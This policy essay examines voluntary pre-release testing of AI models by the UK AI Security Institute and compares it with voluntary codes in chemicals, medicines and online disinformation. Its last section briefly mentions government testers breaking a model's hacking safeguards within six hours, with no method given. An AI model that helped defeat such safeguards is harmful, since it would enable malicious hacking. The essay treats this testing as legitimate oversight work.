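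The interruption also gave British ministers a reason to look for something more secure than goodwill. On 12 October, Narayan set out new protections against AI risks in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he was expected to argue that Britain should develop more of its own AI and depend less on foreign systems. AISI could test British models without asking Washington, but those tests would not show what the leading American models can do.

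The legal changes reported that week would not have given AISI a right to examine models before release either. According to Butcher, the government planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical national infrastructure faced tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Those reports would tell officials about attacks that had already happened.

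### AISI's access since October

Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when the interviewer asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

He had good reason to be cautious, because Britain's memoranda with the labs are still not legally binding and the reports of the reversal mention no treaty or written guarantee. American officials could make the same request before the next launch, and AISI would have no right to notice or appeal. The original request became public only through a leak, so if a lab didn't share a model, Britain might not know at first whether the lab had made that decision itself or American officials had asked it to.

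Anthropic and AISI were still working together on 23 October, when each published its own analysis of the July incident. Both analyses concerned Mythos 5, which AISI already had, so they do not show that AISI had received any new model since the reversal. AISI had also responded to its own security failure. According to Anthropic, internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and AISI reported extensive work on isolating and monitoring the models it tests. Labs now have less reason to fear that giving AISI an unprotected model will lead to another accident.

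Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 came out after the reversal, so the assurances of 12 October cannot show whether AISI tested either model before release. The best places to look for evidence are AISI's reports and the companies' system cards, such as the one in which OpenAI described AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6. The absence of a British test from those documents would not prove that a lab had refused one. For any test they do mention, the start date and the version AISI received would matter as much as the fact that it took place.

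## What voluntary codes achieved in chemicals and medicines

AISI regained its early access through assurances that no court could enforce. Chemical and drug companies have made similar promises for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how well the companies kept them. Two American programmes are especially similar to model testing, because companies volunteered to find out how dangerous their own products were.

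### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that every member had to adopt.

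The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose their own targets. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy this rule by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so.

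King and Lenox could check the results because American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but these were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers compared each facility's emissions with their estimate of what a plant with the same number of workers in the same branch of the industry would normally emit.

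Companies that were members of the program in 1990 tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they did not catch up. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before the code, while members' was less than 2 points higher. King and Lenox suggested that the code might have done more to improve non-members' performance than members', perhaps by drawing public attention to non-members.

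The researchers were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse. Members also improved more slowly relative to their industry, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were.

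Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to the whole company but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

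On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset three to four years of that decline. The earlier draft used fewer plants and found no clear average effect in most of its tests, but increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

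The code seems to have done better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they used a second method, matching members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit was less than a quarter as large. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

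The contrast may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, an AI lab is more likely to keep promises about flaws that hurt its customers than about dangers that mostly affect strangers.

### How poor performers gain from joining

Suppose one chemical company has spent $20 million on cleaner equipment and another has spent nothing. If both join the same code and their neighbours and customers cannot tell which is which, the second company gets the same credit as the first at almost no cost. The first then has less reason to spend the money next time.

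A voluntary scheme can attract the members it least wants, which economists call adverse selection, and members can make less effort once they have joined, which economists call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses both, along with free riding by companies that benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it.

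A dirty company also has more to gain from joining than a clean one. Regulators and campaigners are more likely to target it, and after an accident it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compared this to insurance. But they did not find that dirty companies were joining in large numbers or that clean ones were leaving. Membership stayed much the same through the 1990s, and some large companies had a legitimate reason to join, because a company like DuPont is so closely associated with chemicals that it suffers whenever the industry's reputation does.

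Labs could use AI testing agreements in the same way. Unless somebody publishes what access testers had, customers will give a lab that narrowed testers' access the same credit as one that cooperated fully.

### What outside certification changed

The association accepted part of this criticism. After Lenox presented further results in 2002, a spokesman said the industry had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by a third party.

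*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

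These results cast doubt on the idea that outside auditors can fix a weak code. The most likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management systems. A company can have well-kept records, a trained safety team and a written plan for reducing waste, and still emit as much as before. Six AI companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, who could make the same mistake if they examine a lab's procedures without testing its models.

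### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 43% of the chemicals sold in the largest amounts had no public data on any of six basic types of hazard. Only 7% had some data on all six. The EPA had little power to order tests, so it worked with two industry associations and the campaign group Environmental Defense to launch the High Production Volume Challenge. The programme covered chemicals that companies made or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year.

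A company could "sponsor" a chemical by collecting the existing studies, proposing how to fill the gaps and publishing a basic set of hazard data by the end of 2004. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007), written for Environmental Defense, reviewed the results. The original list had 2,782 chemicals. The EPA removed some and foreign governments took on others, which left 2,164 for industry. Companies sponsored 1,899 of these, or 88%.

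Companies were much slower to deliver data than to volunteer. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had filed final data on 51% of the chemicals they had adopted. They had not filed even a first plan for a fifth of the chemicals. Companies that had been publicly praised for volunteering faced no penalty for being late.

Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points and planned to fill the rest from existing studies, computer estimates and results for similar chemicals. This saved money and laboratory animals, but the EPA or Environmental Defense judged that 83% of the plans they had reviewed needed more testing or might need it. The average grade Environmental Defense gave the plans fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006, perhaps because the most willing companies filed first.

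The EPA's *Basic Information* calls the voluntary effort a success, with more than 2,200 chemicals sponsored and over 8,100 previously unpublished studies released. Its chemical total is higher than Denison's 1,899, apparently because it includes several hundred chemicals that were not on the original list. The total also counts promises to supply data, while Denison's harsher verdict rests mainly on how many companies had kept those promises.

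In the 30 years after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA used this weak law to require tests on only about 200 chemicals. The voluntary programme produced final data on more than 950 in under a decade, but it left the EPA with no good way to get data on the rest.

No company adopted 265 of the chemicals, known as "orphans". The EPA had said it would compel testing for these. It proposed a first rule covering 37 of them in December 2000, but the final rule took more than five years and covered only 17, one of which the EPA later dropped. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) describes the EPA's plan for the last 45 orphans, which was still only a proposal 14 years after the programme began. The EPA could justify tests for 23 of them. It could not show enough human exposure to the other 22, so it proposed that companies notify it before increasing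 production or finding new uses.

### The children's chemical programme

The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program was smaller and more ambitious. The EPA asked companies to help assess the risks that 23 chemicals posed to children, using increasingly detailed data in up to three stages. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 industry groups had volunteered to sponsor 20 of the chemicals, a participation rate of 87%, almost the same as in the larger programme.

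The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) traced what happened to each one over the next ten years:

| Outcome | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No company sponsored it | 3 |
| The sponsor never sent the first stage of data | 5 |
| The sponsor declined to do the further studies the EPA wanted | 6 |
| The sponsor agreed to withdraw it from sale before the EPA could require tests | 1 |
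| The EPA never decided whether it needed more data | 2 |
| The EPA received enough data to assess the risk | 6 |

The EPA had not gone on to assess the risk to children from any of the last six. It had also left out some chemicals that worried parents more, including phthalates, which manufacturers used in plastic toys.

Companies had volunteered for one stage at a time, so a company could stop just when the first results suggested that closer study was needed. An AI lab would be doing much the same if it allowed quick automated tests but refused a longer study after a worrying score.

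The companies were only partly to blame. The EPA explained that one of the three unsponsored chemicals was a pesticide, which fell under a different law, and that nobody still made the other two. The five sponsors that sent nothing had dropped out after the EPA stopped paying for the expert reviews and expected them to pay instead. Neither side had firm deadlines. The sponsors of benzene and toluene delivered their first data three years late, and the EPA took almost three years to respond to another sponsor's submission.

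The inspector general mainly criticized the EPA for never using the right it had reserved to compel testing if companies refused. The EPA began pressing for compulsory tests on only one chemical, a flame retardant, and its maker chose to take it off the market.

### What the EPA could do about a refusal

Before 2016, the EPA could order a test of a chemical only after making several findings, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. To make the risk finding, officials needed evidence of danger before they could require the tests that would show whether the chemical was dangerous. They then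 had to go through a full rule-making process, with public comment and an economic analysis.

In terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, companies could see that a refusal was very unlikely to lead to compulsion. The GAO told Congress that by 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it first. Only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few companies ran them voluntarily.

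Congress amended the law in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now order tests directly when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous, but it must explain why it needs the data. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) notes that the amended law also requires the EPA to formally decide what risk each new chemical poses before a company can manufacture it.

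Under the new power, a company that receives an EPA testing order has to comply or go to court, whereas the sponsors of the children's programme could stop answering. But the power has not made testing quick or certain. The EPA issued its first large group of orders, covering nine chemicals, in January 2021, more than four years after the law changed. In 2024 a federal appeals court cancelled an order for tests on one solvent because the EPA had not justified it well enough.

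### The British medicines code and Novo Nordisk

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has had a code on marketing prescription medicines since 1958. The code includes rules on advertising to doctors, sponsored training and hospitality. Since 1993 a separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), has enforced it at arm's length from the association's other work.

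Anybody can complain, including a rival company or an anonymous employee. A panel rules on the complaint, and either side can appeal to a board with an independent chair. A company that loses must promise in writing to stop and must pay an administrative charge, and the authority publishes a report of the case. In serious cases the authority can also audit the company, reprimand it publicly or refer it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it. A government regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, enforces the law on drug advertising. A company that rejects the authority's jurisdiction has to deal with the regulator instead.

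On 16 March 2023 the ABPI suspended the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had paid for weight-management courses for health professionals, which the training provider advertised on LinkedIn. The authority found that the courses amounted to a large, disguised campaign for Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Saxenda. This was reportedly only the eighth suspension in 40 years.

Novo Nordisk still had to follow the code, but it lost its say within the ABPI and suffered some embarrassing publicity. Later that year the ABPI negotiated a new agreement on drug prices with the government, and the company probably had less influence on it than it would have had as a full member.

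The suspension had no obvious financial cost for Novo Nordisk. The company could still sell its medicines, and it launched its weight-loss drug Wegovy in Britain less than six months into the suspension. Its worldwide sales rose by 31% in 2023, to about 232 billion Danish kroner. Britain was a small part of that total and demand for weight-loss drugs was enormous, so the company could have lost some British business without it showing in these figures. But a company with a product in such demand could clearly survive without its trade association. A leading AI lab would be in a similar position if an industry body expelled it for refusing a test.

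The case still shows the value of a complaints system. Someone outside the company noticed the problem, the authority investigated, and the public learned what had happened. The people who suspected that a lab had skipped an AISI test in September 2026 had no similar body to ask.

### Registering clinical trials

Drug companies and universities could once run several trials of a medicine and publish only the ones that went well. A public register makes this harder, because outsiders can see which trials began and ask what became of them. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. A 1997 law required researchers to register some trials of treatments for serious diseases, but it set no specific penalty for failing to do so. For most other trials, registration was voluntary.

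In September 2004 the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would no longer publish trials that had not been registered. From July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling their first patient, while trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The share of industry trials that named their main outcome also rose, from 66% to 76%.

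Researchers need publications to advance their careers, and companies need them to persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. Although no official had fined anyone, the editors had leverage over both groups because they could reject individual papers.

Journal editors had made trial registration a condition of publication, but many evidently did not compare articles with the register. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials published in 2008. Researchers had properly registered only 46% of them, recording a clear main outcome before the trial ended. Among those, almost a third reported a different main outcome in the journal from the one in the register.

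Congress went further in 2007. It required researchers to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, and to post the results of many of them within a year of completion. Offenders risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. Compliance with the requirement to post results was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that of 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law, only 13% had posted results on time, and 38% had posted them at all by September 2013.

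Clearer regulations took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the new rules. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% in total. This was an improvement, but the FDA had not yet fined anybody for the missing results. The editors had achieved more in a few months of 2005 by applying an unofficial rule than the government did in years with a law it hardly enforced, although posting results takes more work than registering a trial.

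### What the more successful schemes had in common

The American nuclear industry offers another contrast. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

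| Scheme | Who checked | Penalty in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The companies themselves | None | Members improved no faster than others |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Hired certifiers | Unclear | No measurable gain |
| High Production Volume Challenge | The EPA and the public | Very slow test rules | Final data on half the sponsored chemicals |
| Children's chemical programme | Expert panels and the EPA | None | Enough data on 6 of 23 chemicals |
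| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry inspectors | Referral to a strong regulator | Fewer accident risks, in Rees's view |
| British medicines code | A complaints authority | Publicity, audits, rare suspensions | Exposed a serious breach at little visible cost to the firm |
| Journals' registration rule | Editors | No publication | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| US law on trial results | A public register | No fines by 2020 | 41% of results posted on time |

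Andrew King later drew his own list of conditions from such cases, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. They also have an impartial way to judge compliance, often with third parties doing the checking, and a forum for changing the rules.

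The cases here support the first condition most clearly. Outside checks did little for Responsible Care when certifiers had no emissions target to enforce. The two EPA programmes published data showing which companies were late, but the companies remained late. The journals and the nuclear institute did better because failure had a quick, specific consequence, a rejected paper in one case and a visit from the regulator in the other.

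A regulator also has to be willing to act. The EPA had some legal power over the children's programme and the FDA could impose heavy fines, but neither used these powers, and companies acted as if they would not. Expulsion matters only to a company that values membership highly, and Novo Nordisk did not.

Eight schemes are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in many other ways. The nuclear industry, for instance, had few companies, and they competed little with one another. The journals also asked for much less work, since registering a trial takes an afternoon and testing a chemical can take years.

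### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The chemical programmes dealt mostly with products that had been on sale for years. If a sponsor delivered its data in 2007 instead of 2004, people were exposed to the chemical for three more years, but the data were still useful. Pre-deployment testing loses much of its purpose if the results arrive a month late. For AI, the chemical programmes' missed deadlines therefore matter more than their encouraging participation rates.

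Chemicals are also easier to measure than AI models. The results of a 1995 toxicity test on benzene still apply today, and laboratories around the world use the same protocols. But a developer can change a model's safeguards every week, and the model's scores depend partly on how testers elicit its capabilities. King and Lenox could compare 3,606 factories because the law required each one to report its emissions in pounds. Nobody has a similar measure of how dangerous AI models are, so weaknesses in a code for AI labs could go undetected for longer than those in Responsible Care did.

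In other respects, AI testing starts from a better position. Chemical companies supplied their own hazard data, and the EPA checked it afterwards. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, which makes it harder for a lab to choose flattering evidence, provided it gives them proper access. There are only a handful of leading labs, so a government can keep track of each one, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could with reactor operators, but the labs compete far more fiercely than those operators did.

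Publishing results is also harder for AI models than for medicines, because a report on a safeguard that the developer has not yet fixed could help criminals, while a register of clinical trials would help them little. Governments could avoid most of this risk by publishing a register of tests without the findings, listing each model's name, the date testers received it and the kind of access they had. Outsiders would then know when a lab had skipped a test.

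AI has no equivalent of the medical journals yet. The nearest candidates are large customers, insurers and the cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models. They could refuse to buy, insure or offer a model that government testers had not examined. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop frontier models or invest in the labs that do, so they would be less independent than a journal editor.

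## What happened when platforms left online safety codes

Most chemical companies stayed in their voluntary programmes but fell behind on their promises. Twitter, now X, left a European code on disinformation in May 2023, and six months later an industry body expelled it from a similar code in Australia. A European law with heavy fines applied to the company whether or not it signed the code, but Australia had no such law on misinformation.

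### Twitter's exit from the European code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018, and its signatories agreed to a much stronger version in 2022. Each company chose from more than 120 measures covering political advertising, fact-checking, fake accounts and data for researchers. Twitter signed up before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

Signatories also promised regular progress reports on how much advertising revenue they had withheld from people who spread disinformation, how many political adverts they had accepted or rejected, and what manipulative behaviour they had detected, according to PYMNTS's *EU's Breton says Twitter cannot hide from EU regulation*. Early in 2023, before it left the code, Twitter was the only major platform to submit an incomplete report, which was short of data and included no commitment to support fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times'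 *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

The EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, announced Twitter's exit from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in a tweet on 26 May. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation in August (Hendrix, 2023, *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*). His colleague Věra Jourová said the code "remains strong" and planned to meet the remaining signatories in June. Three days after Breton's announcement, Twitter had neither confirmed nor explained its decision, according to Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023).

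Breton threatened Twitter with the coming law because the code gave him no other way to pressure it. Twitter no longer had to report under the code, so outsiders lost a way to compare it with its rivals. The large platforms that stayed had each published five reports by the spring of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*.

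According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, the code's reports were the only source for how many researchers had asked each large platform for public data and how many it had turned away. After leaving the code, X no longer supplied these figures, and the Commission later fined it partly for its treatment of researchers.

### The law that applied anyway

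The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms in the EU, and its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users there. *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that the Commission designated Twitter as one of these services on 25 April 2023, when it had 112 million users. Twitter already knew that the law would cover it when it left the code a month later. The strictest rules took effect for the company on 28 August, so for three months neither they nor the code applied to it.

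Under the Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, public safety and children. They must also pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of adverts and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Act did not turn Twitter's old promises into legal duties. The company had to reduce risks to public debate, and it could do so without paying fact-checkers.

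The Commission could now demand answers from X. X's first risk assessment was due on 28 August but arrived on 14 September, after officials had written to ask about risks to elections. By the following July, the Commission had sent five formal requests for information, interviewed witnesses and tested X's systems itself, according to its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025).

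That decision imposed the first fines under the Act, €120 million in total:

| What X did | Fine |
|---|---|
| Sold "verified" checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account | €45 million |
| Kept an advert archive that was hard to search and unreliable | €35 million |
| Obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data | €40 million |

The Commission imposed these fines for breaches of the Act, not for leaving the code. It dated all three infringements from 28 August 2023, the day the Act began to apply to X, and found no aggravating circumstances. It reduced the fines because the law was new. A company that had stayed in the code but sold the same checkmarks would have broken the same rule.

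The Commission has been slower to decide the questions closest to the code. When it opened its case against X in December 2023, it also planned to examine X's measures against information manipulation, including Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, according to CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The 2025 decision did not cover those measures. In January 2026, the Commission extended the unfinished proceedings to the systems that recommend posts and opened a separate investigation into Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

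People had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. The investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A legal duty to assess risks is much weaker if the company decides which products to assess, and an AI testing law would have the same weakness if labs could decide which models it covered.

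### X's challenge in court

Elon Musk, two X companies and the holding company of his AI firm xAI filed three separate cases against the fine on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The holding company argues that the Commission never designated it under the Act, wrongly treated Musk and his companies as a single business, and fined it for a period before it existed. Among other points listed in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), it also argues that officials read the duties on adverts and researchers too broadly.

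In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The case was still pending then.

Judges have so far mostly backed the Commission in related cases about which companies the strictest rules cover. The EU's General Court rejected challenges from the retailers Zalando and Amazon, which have both appealed, and from the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Amazon briefly won permission to delay publishing its advertising data while its case continued, but a higher court overturned the decision. These rulings make it harder for a large platform to escape the Act altogether, but they do not settle whether the Commission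 calculated X's fine correctly or charged it to the right companies.

X has meanwhile had to promise, in an action plan, to improve its advert archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop banning them from collecting it automatically. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit arrangements were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The law has therefore obtained commitments that the code could not, though more than three years after X left the code.

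### What firms dropped before the code gained legal weight

The 2022 code was always meant to become part of the DSA system. Its signatories asked for this in October 2024, and the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it on 13 February 2025. The change took effect on 1 July, when the text became the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

Signing is still voluntary. When journalists asked about Meta, an EU official said "we cannot force them to stay", according to Agence France-Presse. But under the code's new status, independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms have kept their promises, and a platform has a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark for how well platforms reduce risks. A platform can cite following the code in full as evidence of compliance, and refusing to take part without a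 good explanation may count against it.

Before any of this took effect, the companies rewrote their lists of promises. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has also signed the code, compared the new lists with those from 2022. The totals below count a promise once for each service it covers, so one covering both Facebook and Instagram counts twice.

| Company | Promises in 2022 | Promises in 2025 | Change |
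|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (three services) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (three services) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (four services) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Promises to support fact-checkers fell by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those to help researchers by 52%. Every platform abandoned the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers' requests for data. Promises about running the code itself, such as attending its task force, fell by only 5%.

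LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, dropped promises on media literacy and safe design partly because of "auditing challenges", complaining that the terms were too vague. It had accepted the same wording for more than two years, when no auditor was going to check its compliance. LinkedIn also called fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risks, although it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its own 2024 assessment. Google said the measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its search engine and YouTube. TikTok kept some fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same, so another withdrawal could lead TikTok to drop them too.

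The companies may have had reasons for the cuts other than the new legal status. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer needed promises about political adverts because they had banned them. But even without that category, the average number of promises per service fell by 28%. American politics had also changed. Two weeks before the Commission published the new lists, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked EU rules as censorship and announced an end to the company's American fact-checking programme. Other companies may have wanted to please the incoming Trump administration too. But Meta made the smallest cuts of the four, which is hard to explain if politics was the main cause. It did warn that it might reconsider its fact-checking promises later.

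A company can also drop a promise but keep doing the work, as OpenAI did when it weakened its written commitment to government access but kept giving models to AISI. LinkedIn no longer promised to support fact-checkers, but its risk assessment described using outside ones to review election posts. The count therefore measures what companies were willing to have audited, which may be less than what they do.

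EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, found it incongruous that platforms had accepted these measures when they were voluntary and backed away as the code gained legal force. This makes sense for a company, which risks little by making a promise that nobody enforces. How much the public lost depends on how well the platforms were keeping the promises they dropped, and Democracy Reporting International had already noted concerns that compliance was only partial. A short list of commitments that auditors check could easily achieve more than a longer one that companies ignore. But it could leave a serious gap if companies drop the expensive commitments, as they did with fact-checking.

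If Britain made its agreements with AI labs enforceable, the labs would have the same reason to narrow them first. The published memoranda contain few firm promises, so the labs would be more likely to cut back what they now provide informally, such as models without safeguards or frequent calls with engineers. Parliament could limit this by setting a minimum level of access in the law. The Commission did not have that option with fact-checking, because the DSA does not require platforms to do it.

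### X's removal from the Australian code

Australia's voluntary code on misinformation grew out of a competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms and began in 2021. DIGI, a technology industry association, runs it, but a subcommittee independent of both DIGI and the signatories rules on serious complaints. Twitter was a weak participant in this code too. *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data* (How, 2023) reported that Twitter was the only large company that did not publish how much Australian content it had removed in its 2023 report.

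On 26 September 2023, the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X had apparently removed its tool for reporting political misinformation. Australia was a few weeks from a referendum on the Voice to Parliament, a proposed advisory body for Indigenous people. According to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, the group tried to contact X on 27 September and complained to DIGI in October.

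The subcommittee called X's lack of a tool for reporting posts a "serious breach", and in November DIGI removed X from the code. The ruling covered only the missing tool and made no finding about the content of posts, according to iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"*. Brookes wrote in *Musk shtick* that X had also stopped cooperating with DIGI.

Expulsion was the toughest penalty available, and it released X from its remaining commitments, including the annual report. It also came too late for voters, who had gone to the polls in October. X had an unpaid fine in Australia at the time, but for breaking online safety rules separate from the code.

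The code kept some influence over the companies that stayed. Google, TikTok and Meta responded to earlier criticism from the communications regulator by reporting on how they dealt with AI, according to the regulator's own account (ACMA, 2024). The regulator could comment on their reports but could not enforce the code. A government bill to give it enforcement powers failed at the end of 2024. The industry's code was then the only instrument covering misinformation in Australia, as the University of Technology Sydney explained when DIGI reviewed the code the following year (UTS, 2025).

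### Which code AI testing resembles

X faced almost no penalty for leaving either code. European officials could still demand its documents, fine it and require changes, because the DSA gave them those powers over every large platform. In Australia, neither DIGI nor the communications regulator had any further power over how X dealt with misinformation. Both departures drew bad publicity, but X did not rejoin either code.

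British AI testing is much closer to the Australian case, because no law requires labs to give AISI early access. In some ways it is weaker than the Australian code, which had annual reports and an independent panel that could find a breach. Anybody with an X account could also see that the reporting tool had gone, while a skipped AI test usually leaves no public trace.

American officials have more power over a lab that withdraws from a testing agreement than Australia had over X, as the export order against Anthropic showed. But unlike a platform under the DSA, the lab has no published list of duties to follow.

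In the EU, AI developers are in roughly the position X was in after August 2023, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign its Code of Practice. OpenAI also has duties under the DSA's rules on risk assessment and audits, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. A lab that withdrew from testing in Britain would still have to meet these European obligations, but they would not require it to give AISI a copy of the model.

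Europe's approach would also need to work much faster for AI. The Commission fined X about 30 months after the company left the code. At that pace, a regulator that objected to the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 would reach a decision in March 2029, when the model would probably be obsolete. Later cases may go faster, since this was the first under a new law, but even a year would be far too long for a test that has to happen before release.

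A fine can also be too small to deter a lab. X's €120 million fine (about $137 million) was less than half of the $280 million that a 30-day wait would cost the lab in the earlier example. A company that expected only a fine of that size would do better by launching and paying it. The Commission can add daily penalties until a platform obeys, which works for an advert archive because the company can still repair it, but once a lab has launched a model, it can no longer have it tested before launch.

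## Whether testing gets worse when time is short

A lab can agree to a pre-release test and still spoil it by giving testers access only a few days before launch. The harm depends on what the testers would have done with more time.

A short test can show that a model is dangerous, but passing one is only weak evidence that a model is safe. In April 2026, AISI's experts needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. If they had found nothing in that time, there would still have been little reason to conclude that the safeguards were secure.

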